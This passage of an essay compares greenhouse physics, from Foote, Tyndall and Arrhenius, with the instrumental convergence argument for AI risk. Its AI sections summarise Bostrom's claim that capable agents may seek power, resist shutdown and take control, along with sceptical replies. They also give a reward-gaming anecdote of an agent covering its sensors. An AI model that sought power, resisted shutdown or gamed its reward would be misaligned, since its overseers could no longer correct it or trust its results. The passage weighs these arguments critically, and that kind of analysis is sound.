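# Greenhouse physics before observed warming, and whether the theory behind AI risk has been tested as well

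## The two cases and how to judge a warning that rests on theory

A theory-first argument predicts an effect from a mechanism, the chain of causes that would produce it, before anyone has observed the effect. Warnings of large harms often take this form because it may be too late to prevent the harm once people can see it. Anyone who has to act on these warnings must decide when a mechanism deserves belief before anyone has seen the harm it predicts.

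The warning about global warming at first rested on theory. Between 1859 and 1967, scientists worked out how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, before most of their colleagues accepted that anyone had detected human-caused warming. That warming is now plain in the records. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025, relative to the 1850–1900 average, compared with an observed rise of 1.39 °C.

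The other warning concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that power and survival would be useful to capable AI systems with many different goals, so these systems would pursue both and might permanently take control from humanity. The thesis behind this argument is called instrumental convergence. Nobody has seen the catastrophe its proponents fear. How far the thesis deserves the trust that greenhouse physics had earned by 1967 depends on how well people have tested it, and "tested" can mean several things.

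### Why a convincing mechanism is not enough

Medicine has long experience of mechanisms that sounded right but turned out to be wrong. Dr Benjamin Spock, whose child care advice reached millions of parents, told them to put babies to sleep on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die. The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson recounts that people followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

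Cardiologists made a similar mistake. Studies had linked disturbed heart rhythms to higher death rates, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the disturbances. In the words of the doctors' newsletter Sensible Medicine, it "made perfect sense that suppressing bad things would help people". Doctors used the drugs for a decade before a randomised trial, CAST, showed that the drugs were killing patients.

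Each step in those two arguments was plausible, but nobody had an observation connecting the treatment itself with the outcome. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) defends a rule that would have prevented both errors. Establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism explains the correlation. By that standard, a theory-first argument cannot establish its conclusion, because by definition it lacks the data on correlation. Doctors can work with so strict a rule because they can usually run a trial, but nobody can run a trial that needs a second Earth.

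*Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) offers a more permissive standard. Reasoning from a mechanism can count as evidence that a treatment works, provided the chain of inference has no gaps and the reasoner has accounted for the system's complexity. Spock's advice fails the second condition because it addressed only one way a sleeping baby might die. The conditions are sensible but hard to apply by thought alone, since people seldom see the gaps in their own reasoning. The greenhouse case is useful because scientists spent about a century finding and closing the gaps.

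### The Earth's energy balance

Virtually all the energy that enters or leaves the Earth's climate does so as radiation. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun, according to teaching material from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts, so the average over the whole planet is about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air, ice and ground reflect about 100 of those watts, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest full assessment by the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. The Earth absorbs the remaining 240.

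It has to lose the same amount, or it would go on heating up. Every warm body gives off radiation, and the Earth, being far cooler than the Sun, gives off infrared radiation, the invisible kind that one feels as heat from a stove. For an ideal radiating surface the power per square metre is σT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the outflow equal to the inflow gives the temperature:

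σT⁴ = 240, so T = (240 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K, or −18 °C

The real average at the surface is 288 K, or 15 °C. In *Planetary Energy Balance*, a set of university lecture slides, Yu calls the 33-degree difference from the calculated temperature the greenhouse effect. The calculation is simplified because it keeps the reflected share of sunlight as it is today, although clouds account for nearly half of that share and a planet without water vapour would have no clouds. With the 53 watts that Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues give for reflection under cloudless skies, the result is about 267 K, which is still below freezing.

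The 33 degrees come from gases in the air that absorb infrared radiation. A surface at 288 K gives off about 390 watts per square metre, but only 239 reach space. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air, let infrared radiation through, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it, and the air that holds them radiates in turn, partly upwards and partly back down. Hansen and colleagues (2008) point out in *Target atmospheric CO2* that the radiation that escapes comes on average from the middle of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where the temperature is about 255 K. So the planet radiates to space as the calculation requires, but mostly from several kilometres up, and the air below is warmer.

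When carbon dioxide increases, radiation escapes to space from higher altitudes, where the air is colder and so radiates less. The Earth then emits less energy than it receives, and it warms until the two are equal again. The popular comparison to a pane of glass leaves this out. *Simple Models of Climate Change* (2025), part of the American Institute of Physics's history of climate science, traces this omission to treating the atmosphere as a single slab, which nearly all scientists did for more than a century after the 1820s.

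Climate scientists divide the calculation of warming into two stages. Radiative forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that something like added carbon dioxide causes before temperatures respond. A feedback is a response to warming that increases or reduces the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues put the two stages together in one line:

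ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

Here ΔN is the change in the balance between incoming and outgoing energy, ΔF is the forcing, ΔT is the warming, and α is the extra energy the planet gains per degree of warming. In a stable climate α is negative, because a warmer planet loses more energy than it gains. Warming stops when ΔN returns to zero, at ΔT = −ΔF/α.

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take about half a watt. *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?* (Hansen, 2007) compares this to the forcing from a Sun 2% brighter. If a warmer Earth did nothing except radiate more, each degree of warming would send roughly 3.8 extra watts per square metre to space, and about 1 °C would restore the balance. The known feedbacks reduce the extra radiation per degree to about 1.16 watts per square metre (α ≈ −1.16), which gives a warming of 3.4 °C. After weighing this against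 other evidence, including ancient climates, the IPCC puts the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated it in 1896.

### Agents and goals

The AI argument needs fewer terms and no physics. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A final goal is a goal it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For example, a woman might hope to sail round the world while her brother hopes to see his children through university. Their final goals differ, but both want money to achieve them. A stranger could guess that they want money without knowing anything about either of them.

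Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended this kind of guess to artificial agents and named the result the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The list includes survival even for an agent that does not value its own existence, as long as its goal lies in the future and the agent could help achieve it. "Power-seeking" is the general term for acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve one's goals, whether by gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

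In the mathematical versions of the argument, and in much of the training of real systems, the goal is represented by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. The agent tries to make that number large, but the rule may not capture what its designers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent whose reward depended on keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head.

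Researchers call a system misaligned when it has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument for catastrophic risk from AI, points out that the term is broad enough to include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

### Five checks

The greenhouse argument became credible by stages, and each stage suggests a check that one can try on other warnings.

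1. Researchers have tested the parts separately. For the greenhouse effect this meant measuring how much heat radiation each gas absorbs in a laboratory, where nothing depended on any theory of climate.
2. They have combined the parts into a number. A mechanism can be perfectly real and too weak to matter. AIP quotes a weather expert who complained in 1939 that "without numerical values our deductions are only opinions".
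3. They have answered the strongest objection. In the greenhouse case, critics held that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed all the radiation it could, so that adding more would change nothing.
4. Their calculation meets all the known constraints at once. Energy has to balance at the top of the atmosphere and at the ground, and rising air carries heat as well as radiation does. A calculation that respects one of these facts and ignores another can go badly wrong.
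5. Predictions that could have failed have come true. A forecast that would fit any outcome earns nothing here.

These checks may favour the greenhouse case, because people who already knew the theory was right drew them from its history. The first check suits physics unusually well, since a carbon dioxide molecule absorbs the same wavelengths in a laboratory tube as in the sky, apart from known effects of pressure and temperature. An agent in a small experiment may be a poor guide to a far more capable one. If the AI argument does badly on that check, it may be because its subject is hard to experiment on, which would leave open whether the argument is true.

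Hindsight also makes the early steps look more impressive than they were. According to AIP, scientists before digital computers proposed many explanations of climate change with a few equations, and the best of these showed only that some factor could have an effect of roughly the right size. Wrong theories did that too, so the first two checks are weak on their own, and the other three should carry most of the weight. The third and fourth have some support from outside climate science, since they are much the same as the medical standard of an unbroken chain that allows for complexity.

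A warning can score poorly on these checks and still be true. In 1900 the greenhouse theory had passed perhaps two of the five, and it was right. The checks measure how much belief the evidence supports at a given date, but how much precaution to take also depends on the stakes.

### Existence, size and harm

Disputes about both warnings tend to conflate three claims: that the mechanism exists, that its effect is large, and that it will cause harm. Each needs its own evidence. Aronson, writing about drugs for The BMJ, similarly distinguishes evidence that a mechanism exists from evidence that it produces the outcome in question.

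For carbon dioxide, the claims about existence, size and harm can be judged separately. Laboratory measurements of absorption establish that the effect exists. Its size, expressed in the 3.93 watts and the 3 °C, is still uncertain, and clouds are the largest source of that uncertainty. The harm depends on much besides physics, such as where people live, what they grow and how well they can adapt. A person can consistently accept the first claim and dispute the others.

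Thorstad similarly divides the AI argument into three claims. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks for it, and even fewer try to rule the world.

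The AI argument differs from the climate argument in an important way because it has an additional step, from power being useful to an agent pursuing it. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation whenever the right wavelengths reach it, but an agent can recognise that power would be useful and still not pursue it. Bostrom's original statement of the thesis makes this step with the single word "implying". The size of the effect here is how strongly the usefulness of power weighs against everything else the agent wants, and Bostrom gives no figure for that.

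Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. He expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents that could do the most harm.

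## Test the parts separately, as Tyndall did with gases

French scientists outlined the greenhouse effect decades before anyone knew which gases caused it. In 1824 the mathematician Joseph Fourier argued that the atmosphere warms the ground because heat arriving as light gets through the air more easily than "non-luminous heat" gets out (as translated in *Greenhouse Giants*, Hansen 2024). Physicists now call this outgoing heat infrared radiation.

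Fourier was reasoning from a box built by the Genevan naturalist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure, who lined it with black cork and covered it with layers of glass. Saussure took it around Mont Blanc and found that it grew much hotter under the glass than outside, and reached the same temperature at every altitude. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, describes how Fourier compared the atmosphere to this box and how Claude Pouillet then wrote the first equation for the balance between light and dark (infrared) rays. But neither man could explain, except in general terms, why air should hold back dark rays. Air is a mixture, and as far as they knew the effect could have come from the oxygen, the nitrogen or a trace of some other gas. Testing each gas separately in a laboratory could show which gases were responsible.

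### Eunice Foote's glass cylinders

Eunice Foote, an American inventor, was the first person known to have tested gases separately with climate in mind. For *Circumstances affecting the Heat of the Sun's Rays* (1856), she used an air pump and two glass cylinders, each with a thermometer inside. She filled the cylinders with different gases, waited until their temperatures matched, set them in sun or shade and read the thermometers every two or three minutes. Compressed air heated up more than thin air, and damp air more than dry. In sunlight the thermometer reached 104 °F in hydrogen, 106 °F in ordinary air, 108 °F in oxygen and 125 °F (52 °C) in carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide also took many times as long to cool.

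Geologists of the time believed that before the coal beds formed, the air had held far more carbon dioxide and the climate had been much warmer. Some attributed the warmth to heat left over from the Earth's formation, but Foote proposed that carbon dioxide had caused it. She wrote that if the air had once contained more of the gas, it must have been warmer, both from the gas's own action and from the greater weight of the atmosphere.

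Foote was right about carbon dioxide, but her experiment could not show why it warmed. *Understanding Eunice Foote's 1856 Experiments* (Ortiz and Jackson, 2020) lists three ways the gas could have warmed. It may have absorbed the short-wave infrared in sunlight, some of which passes through glass. The sun also heated the glass, which then warmed the gas by contact. And the hot glass gave off long-wave infrared, which the gas absorbed. Only the last of these is how the greenhouse effect begins, and Foote could not separate it from the others. She also did not have exact pressures for her gases. In her readings, oxygen came out four degrees hotter than hydrogen although neither gas has a greenhouse effect, which suggests that something besides infrared absorption was affecting her thermometers.

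Foote's work was then forgotten for a century and a half. A British journal reprinted her husband's paper on the sun's heat but not hers, and the only European notices that Ortiz and Jackson mention are two summaries of eight lines each. Three years after her, the Irish physicist John Tyndall began the experiments that made him famous, and he did not mention her. Salon's *Remembering Eunice Foote, the suffragette-scientist who prophesied climate change* (2020) reports an argument that he had not heard of her, because he would otherwise have started with carbon dioxide and water vapour rather than dry air, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen. The argument is circumstantial, but Roland Jackson, Tyndall's biographer, writes in *John Tyndall* that there is no evidence anyone in Europe knew of her discovery.

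Jackson credits Foote with discovering that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat, while Hansen objects to crediting her with the infrared effect. They disagree less than it seems, because Foote was the first to connect the heating of carbon dioxide with the Earth's climate, and Tyndall was the first to isolate the radiation responsible.

### Tyndall's apparatus

Tyndall worked at the Royal Institution in London. He came to the subject through his interest in glaciers, and he also hoped to learn about molecules from how they absorb radiation.

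In his first attempts, in the spring of 1859, Tyndall sent heat from a cube of hot water down a tube to a thermopile, which turns a difference in temperature between its two faces into an electric current. The current moved the needle of a galvanometer. When he let dry air, oxygen, hydrogen or nitrogen into the tube, the needle stayed where it was. In *The Bakerian Lecture* (1861), Tyndall explains why he did not trust this result. A gas could absorb a small percentage of the heat from a weak source without his noticing, while a strong source pushed the needle high on its scale, where moving it one more degree took about twenty times as much heat as it did lower down.

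He fixed this by shining a second heat source on the other face of the thermopile. When the two sources balanced, the needle stood at zero, where it was most sensitive, however much heat was crossing the tube. Any gas that absorbed even a little of that heat would upset the balance. He began on 9 May, and on 18 May he wrote in his journal that "the subject is completely in my hands". But he later set aside the results of seven weeks' work in 1859 and another seven in 1860, mostly because he could not keep his heat source steady enough.

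In the version of the apparatus Tyndall finally trusted, the heat came from the blackened face of a copper cube full of boiling water. The radiation first crossed a small vacuum chamber, which kept the gas from touching the source and cooling it. Cold water flowing around the chamber carried off any heat conducted along the metal. The radiation then passed through a plate of rock salt into a polished brass tube four feet long, and out through a second plate at the far end, where a metal cone directed it onto one face of the thermopile. A second hot cube warmed the other face, and Tyndall used a fine screw to adjust a screen in front of that cube until the needle read zero. To measure a gas, he emptied the tube with an air pump, zeroed the needle, let in the dried gas and read the deflection.

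The tube's rock salt ends mattered because a glass plate a tenth of an inch thick stops all the radiation from a source at the temperature of boiling water. Tyndall thought glass had misled an earlier experimenter, Dr Franz of Berlin, who had reported that three feet of air absorbed 3.54% of the heat from a lamp. By his account, most of the lamp's heat had gone into warming the glass ends, which then radiated onto the thermopile. When Franz let in air, it cooled the glass, and the drop in radiation looked like absorption. Franz had also ranked carbon dioxide below oxygen as an absorber.

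### What the gases absorbed

Tyndall measured heat in units, each the amount needed to move the needle from zero to one degree. In one series, 308 units passed through the empty tube, and air without its moisture and carbon dioxide absorbed about one unit, or a third of one per cent. Oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen each absorbed about the same amount. Olefiant gas (now called ethylene) is as transparent to the eye as air, but it absorbed 81% of the heat. Tyndall found this so hard to believe that he repeated the experiment several hundred times.

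Tyndall varied the amount of carbon dioxide, measuring it by its pressure in inches of mercury (thirty inches make one atmosphere). The last column here extends the rate he found for small quantities, seven units per inch, to larger ones.

| Carbon dioxide (inches of mercury) | Absorption measured | Absorption if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |
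| 10 | 36 | 70 |
| 15 | 48 | 105 |

The first three rows and the last three come from different series that do not join smoothly, but the trend is clear. Fifteen times as much gas absorbed only about six times as much heat. Tyndall saw the same flattening in nearly every gas and vapour he tried. He reasoned that the first portion of gas removes many of the rays the gas can absorb, leaving fewer for each later portion. Forty years later this flattening became the basis of the strongest objection to the carbon dioxide theory.

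Water vapour impressed him more. On 20 November 1860 he compared purified air, which absorbed about 1 unit, with untreated laboratory air, which absorbed 15. He attributed at least 13 of those units to the vapour. Subtracting the purified air's 1 unit as well leaves about 1 for the carbon dioxide in the room and the sulphur fumes from his lamps.

Another physicist, Gustav Magnus, had found that moisture made no difference to how much heat air absorbed, so Tyndall tried again with a new tube and a hotter source. His second memoir, *On the Absorption and Radiation of Heat by Gaseous Matter* (1862), records that he nearly came to agree with Magnus. In one early trial, "dried" air moved the needle 26 degrees and undried air moved it 30. He then noticed that he had connected his drying tubes in the wrong order, so the air picked up moisture again after losing it. When he corrected the order, the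 reading for dried air fell below 5 degrees. Within days he found that the vapour in ordinary air absorbed at least thirty times as much heat as the air itself.

In the same memoir, Tyndall reports that carbon dioxide absorbs 90 times as much radiant heat as air, with both gases at full atmospheric pressure. In 1861 he had estimated that it absorbs nearly 100 times as much as oxygen. The two results agree well, given that they came from different instruments with heat sources at 100 °C and about 270 °C. The exact ratio is less reliable, because the measured absorption of air kept shrinking as Tyndall got better at removing impurities.

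### What the gases gave off

For the atmosphere to send heat back to the ground, a gas that absorbs heat must also radiate it. Tyndall tested this by passing each gas over a hot copper ball hidden behind a metal screen, so that only the rising column of warm gas faced the thermopile. Oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen had no more effect than air, whose radiation he had already balanced out. Carbon monoxide moved the needle 12 degrees, carbon dioxide 18, nitrous oxide 29 and olefiant gas 53. The gases ranked in the same order for radiation as they had for absorption.

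Another confirmation came from a result that at first made Tyndall fear he had never been measuring absorption at all. With alcohol vapour in the tube, letting in dry air should have increased the absorption slightly, but the needle swung back past zero to the other side. Then it occurred to him that air heats up when it rushes into a near-vacuum, and that the warmed vapour might be radiating. If so, the effect should persist without an outside source of heat. He removed both heat sources, and the needle still moved. The vapours that radiated most strongly in this test were the ones that had absorbed most strongly in the others.

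### A tube is not a column of air

By 1862, Tyndall had shown which gases absorb infrared radiation and that the same gases emit it. He had not measured how absorption varies with wavelength, because a thermopile measures only the total radiation that reaches it. He also had not worked out what these gases do in a whole atmosphere or given any figure for warming.

The amounts of gas in Tyndall's tubes were not far from those in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide made up about 286 parts per million of the air in 1856, and if all of it had settled into a pure layer at ground pressure, the layer would have been roughly 2.4 metres deep, twice the length of his brass tube. But the atmosphere spreads that gas through many kilometres of air that gets thinner and colder with height. Tyndall could not change the pressure in a tube of fixed length without also changing the amount of gas, so he could not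 tell how the same amount would behave when spread thinly. He did find that a comparison made at one pressure might not hold at another. At one inch of mercury, carbon dioxide absorbed more than twice as much as carbon monoxide, but at thirty inches the two absorbed equally. His heat sources were also much hotter than the ground, and a hotter body gives off a different mix of wavelengths.

A deeper difference is that Tyndall's tube measured how much heat from a hot source got through a gas, while the Earth's heat loss depends on what the high, cold air radiates to space. According to the American Institute of Physics's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a later tube experiment misled scientists for decades because they still thought of the atmosphere as a single slab. Testing a gas in a tube was reasonable, but they were wrong to apply the result directly to the planet.

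### What a careful reader could believe in 1870

Such a reader had good reason to believe that water vapour and carbon dioxide keep the Earth's surface warmer, and that more of either would tend to warm it further. Tyndall's evidence was unusually strong for its time. He had got similar results with different instruments, traced his own errors, and found emission where he expected it from his absorption measurements. The reader might have been a little less sure about water vapour because of Magnus.

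Tyndall's measurements could not establish how much changes in these gases had affected the climate. He wrote in 1861 that such changes might have produced all the changes of climate that geologists had discovered, and he called the gases "true causes, the extent alone of the operation remaining doubtful". With the extent unknown, they might explain an ice age or be only a minor cause among many. He later grew more cautious. According to Hansen, Tyndall judged in a letter of 1 June 1866 that radiative changes alone were unlikely to be the root cause of the glacial periods.

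Tyndall's measurements also gave nobody a reason to worry about coal smoke. Jackson notes that Tyndall never wrote about human effects on the climate, and that his concern about coal was that America had more of it than Britain. Someone warning about warming in 1870 could have described a real mechanism but not estimated how much warming it would cause. Crawford explains that an estimate required measuring how much heat from a body at about 15 °C is absorbed by water vapour and carbon dioxide in the quantities found in the atmosphere. No laboratory could do that in the next thirty years, and Arrhenius eventually took his figures from measurements of moonlight.

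## Turn the parts into a number, as Arrhenius did in 1896

Svante Arrhenius, a physical chemist in Stockholm, took up the question Tyndall had left open of how much the temperature would change if the air held more or less carbon dioxide. He was thinking about ice ages rather than burning coal. Soon after joining the Stockholm Högskola, a private college, in 1891, he founded the Stockholm Physics Society, whose fortnightly meetings drew geologists and meteorologists. Crawford describes a lively debate there in 1893 about why ice had once covered Scandinavia. The members did not favour James Croll's explanation that slow changes in the Earth's orbit were the cause.

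One of them, the geologist Arvid Högbom, had been working out where carbon dioxide comes from and where it goes. Volcanoes supply it, and the weathering of rocks removes it from the air and leaves it in limestone. Högbom estimated that limestone and similar rocks hold about 25,000 times as much carbon dioxide as the air. All of it had passed through the air at some time, so a small, long-lasting imbalance between supply and removal could have multiplied the amount in the air or cut it drastically.

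Arrhenius wanted to know how far carbon dioxide would have to fall to cause an ice age. A rough calculation in early 1895 suggested a drop of about half, and he spent most of that year on the full calculation. He told a friend it was "unbelievable that so trifling a matter has cost me a full year". Crawford reports estimates that the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations by hand.

### Moonlight as a source of data

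Arrhenius (1896), in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, writes that he could not afford the apparatus to measure directly how strongly the air absorbs the ground's radiation. ("Carbonic acid" was then the usual name for carbon dioxide.) He instead used observations that the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made between 1885 and 1887 while trying to find the temperature of the moon.

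The sunlit moon gives off infrared radiation, which crosses the whole atmosphere to reach an observer. When the moon is low, its rays slant through more air and so through more carbon dioxide. On a damp night they also pass through more water vapour. Langley had spread the radiation out with a prism of rock salt and measured it at 21 angles with a bolometer, a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. Arrhenius hoped to work out how much radiation each gas had removed at each angle by comparing different nights.

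In modern notation, he assumed that the intensity reaching the ground was

I = I₀ · x^K · y^W

Here I₀ is the intensity before the rays enter the atmosphere. K is the amount of carbon dioxide they cross, with K = 1 for a moon directly overhead. W is the amount of water vapour they cross, with W = 1 for a moon overhead when the air at the ground holds 10 grams per cubic metre. x is the fraction of the radiation that one unit of carbon dioxide lets through, and y is the same fraction for water vapour. At one of the angles, x was 0.934 and y was 0.775, so a unit of carbon dioxide stopped about 7% of the radiation and a unit of water vapour about 22%.

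Three good nights would have been enough to find the three unknowns at each angle, but Langley's figures were so irregular that the radiation often seemed to grow stronger after crossing more gas. Arrhenius suspected that the cause was changes in the sky's clearness too slight to see. He multiplied the readings from each period of observation by a correction factor, ranging from 1 to 2.31, to make the periods comparable. He then found the coefficients by least squares, the standard way of fitting a formula to scattered data.

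Arrhenius had a reason to trust the result. A gas cannot strengthen the radiation passing through it, and if the data had been worthless, about half of the 42 coefficients should have implied that it did. Only three did. The test was sensible, but it could not rule out that a coefficient attributed one gas's absorption to the other. That was a real risk because K and W both increase when the moon is low. Arrhenius noticed the problem and thought it would matter little. According to Crawford, Langley had warned that his own investigation yielded "no conclusion which we are absolutely sure of".

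### A single layer of air

Arrhenius added up the absorption over all 21 angles, weighting each by how much heat a body at 15 °C gives off there. Because the ground radiates in every direction, most rays cross the air at a slant. He calculated that the total loss was the same as if every ray had crossed 1.61 times the vertical thickness of the atmosphere. Dufresne (2009) reworks the whole calculation in his French thesis, *L'effet de serre*, and notes that many radiation programs still use this shortcut, with a value of 1.66. For average air, with K and W both equal to 1, Arrhenius found that the atmosphere absorbed 78.5% of the ground's radiation.

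To get from absorption to temperature, he treated the atmosphere as one layer at one temperature. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, set out a simplified version that leaves out the heat carried by winds and rising air. Suppose the layer lets all sunlight through and absorbs a fraction e of the infrared radiation from the ground. A body that absorbs a fraction e also emits a fraction e of what an ideal radiator would, so the layer sends eσTₐ⁴ upwards and the same amount downwards, where Tₐ is its temperature. If T is the temperature of the ground, the layer's own balance is

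2eσTₐ⁴ = eσT⁴, so Tₐ⁴ = T⁴/2

At the top of the atmosphere, the radiation that gets through from the ground and the radiation from the layer must together equal the 240 watts per square metre of sunlight that the Earth absorbs:

(1 − e)σT⁴ + eσTₐ⁴ = 240

Substituting for Tₐ⁴ gives

T⁴ = 240 / (σ(1 − e/2))

With e = 0, the ground is at 255 K, as in the earlier calculation for a bare planet. With e = 0.78, the ground is at about 288.6 K, close to the real average of 288 K, and the layer is at about 243 K. Raising e by 0.02, to 0.80, warms the ground by 1.2 °C, to about 289.8 K. Data that needed correction factors of up to 2.31 are unlikely to give the absorbed fraction that precisely. The formula also can't give a ground temperature above 303 K, however much gas one adds, because at that point the layer already absorbs everything (e = 1).

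Arrhenius knew that the real atmosphere is not all at one temperature. He estimated that the air absorbing the ground's radiation lies on average only 233 metres up, while the air radiating to space lies at about 15,000 metres and is about 42 °C colder. He calculated that correcting for this would increase the warming, but that correcting for clouds would reduce it by nearly as much, so he went back to the simple formula. Dufresne finds the treatment of clouds unrealistic. Arrhenius had assumed that a surface that reflects sunlight well emits infrared radiation poorly, which is badly wrong for snow, at least.

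### Letting the humidity follow

Arrhenius also allowed for the further warming caused by extra water vapour in warmer air. He assumed that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, would stay the same as the temperature changed. The American Institute of Physics explains that this feedback is also why he concentrated on carbon dioxide, the scarcer gas. Water vapour varies from day to day with the temperature, while volcanoes set the level of carbon dioxide over geological time, so carbon dioxide could regulate the temperature.

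One can retrace the steps for the belt between 30° and 40° north, where his tables give an average temperature of 15.3 °C and a value of W close to 1. Doubling the carbon dioxide raises the absorbed fraction from 0.785 to about 0.86. The one-layer formula then gives a warming of about 4.6 °C. Air that much warmer holds nearly a third more vapour at the same relative humidity, which raises the absorbed fraction again, to nearly 0.88. The total warming is then 5.7 °C, the figure Arrhenius printed.

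He did this for belts of ten degrees of latitude from 70° north to 60° south, in each season and for five different amounts of carbon dioxide. These are some of the yearly averages from the table in which Arrhenius gave the results, in °C, with the amount of gas in the air of his day as 1:

| Latitude | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70° N | −3.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
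| 30–40° N | −3.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| 0–10° N | −3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 40–50° S | −3.4 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

For a doubling, the warming everywhere is between about 5 and 6 °C. The effect of adding gas also shrinks in a regular way. Going from 0.67 to 1 multiplies the gas by about 1.5, and so does going from 1 to 1.5, and each step is worth a little over 3 °C. Arrhenius put this as a rule: when the gas increases in geometric progression, the temperature rises nearly in arithmetic progression. As a formula,

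ΔT ≈ S · log₂(C/C₀)

where C/C₀ is the ratio of the new amount of gas to the old and S is the warming for a doubling. With S = 5.7, the rule predicts 9.0 °C for a tripling at 30–40° north, against 8.8 in the table. Arrhenius claimed it only for the range he had examined. The rule is the reason a single figure, the warming per doubling, is enough to describe the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

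The table also shows more warming towards the poles than at the equator, and usually more in winter than in summer. Arrhenius's numbers only partly support the common claim that he predicted the strong warming of the Arctic. When he allowed for differences in cloudiness between latitudes in an addendum, the largest effect moved to about 25° from the equator. He expected retreating snow to expose darker ground and shift the maximum back towards the poles, but this was a judgement that the table did not include.

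Arrhenius got the answer he had hoped for on the ice ages. Geologists required the land between 40° and 50° north to have been 4 to 5 °C cooler, and he calculated that this would happen if carbon dioxide fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 of its level in his day. He took that level to be 300 parts per million, so the ice-age figure would be 165 to 186. Archer and Pierrehumbert give the true value as 180 to 200. Arrhenius did not convince his own society, though. Crawford records that by May 1895 Högbom himself had sided with those who thought the Earth's poles had moved.

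### How the errors cancelled

A warming of 5 to 6 °C is only a little above the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Dufresne went through Arrhenius's calculation in the hope of turning it into a simple model of the greenhouse effect, and concluded that the result was entirely fortuitous. According to Archer and Pierrehumbert, the standard view until recently was the opposite, that Arrhenius had got the absorption of the gases more or less right.

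The trouble began with Langley's rock-salt prism, which sorted radiation by angle. Converting an angle into a wavelength requires knowing how strongly rock salt bends each wavelength, and in 1886 physicists had measured this only up to 2.3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Langley extended the curve beyond that point as a straight line, and Arrhenius used the same line, which put the angles that mattered most at wavelengths from about 10 to 24 microns. But the relation is not straight, and Langley's measurements actually stopped short of 15 microns. Arrhenius therefore had no data on the band around 15 microns, where carbon dioxide produces most of its greenhouse effect.

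Arrhenius's coefficients imply that carbon dioxide absorbs on average about 30% of the radiation between 5 and 13 microns, although it actually absorbs very little there. Part of this was absorption by water vapour, which his method failed to separate from that of carbon dioxide. Dufresne thinks Arrhenius should have found almost no effect from carbon dioxide with the measurements he had.

The error was hard to see because Arrhenius's total was close to the modern value. For fairly dry air, he had the atmosphere absorbing 63% of the ground's radiation, and Dufresne got 66% with a modern radiation program. But when carbon dioxide is quadrupled, the absorbed fraction rises by 0.21 in Arrhenius's table and by only 0.025 in the modern calculation. Arrhenius was right that the total mattered less than how it changed as the gases increased, but his figure for that change was about eight times too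 large. Even the close match in the total is hard to explain. Dufresne used the published coefficients to recalculate the share of moonlight that gets through the atmosphere, and the result was nearly twice Arrhenius's figure for radiation from the ground. The difference in temperature between the moon and Earth is too small to explain that gap.

With correct absorption figures, the calculation would have given a warming well below the modern range. If quadrupling the gas raises e by 0.025, doubling it raises e by perhaps half that, and the one-layer formula then gives about 0.7 °C of warming. In humid air the change is smaller still. Dufresne gets almost no warming. Archer and Pierrehumbert get about 1 °C, starting from a cool surface at about 280 K and including the extra water vapour, and they say that a warmer starting point gives less.

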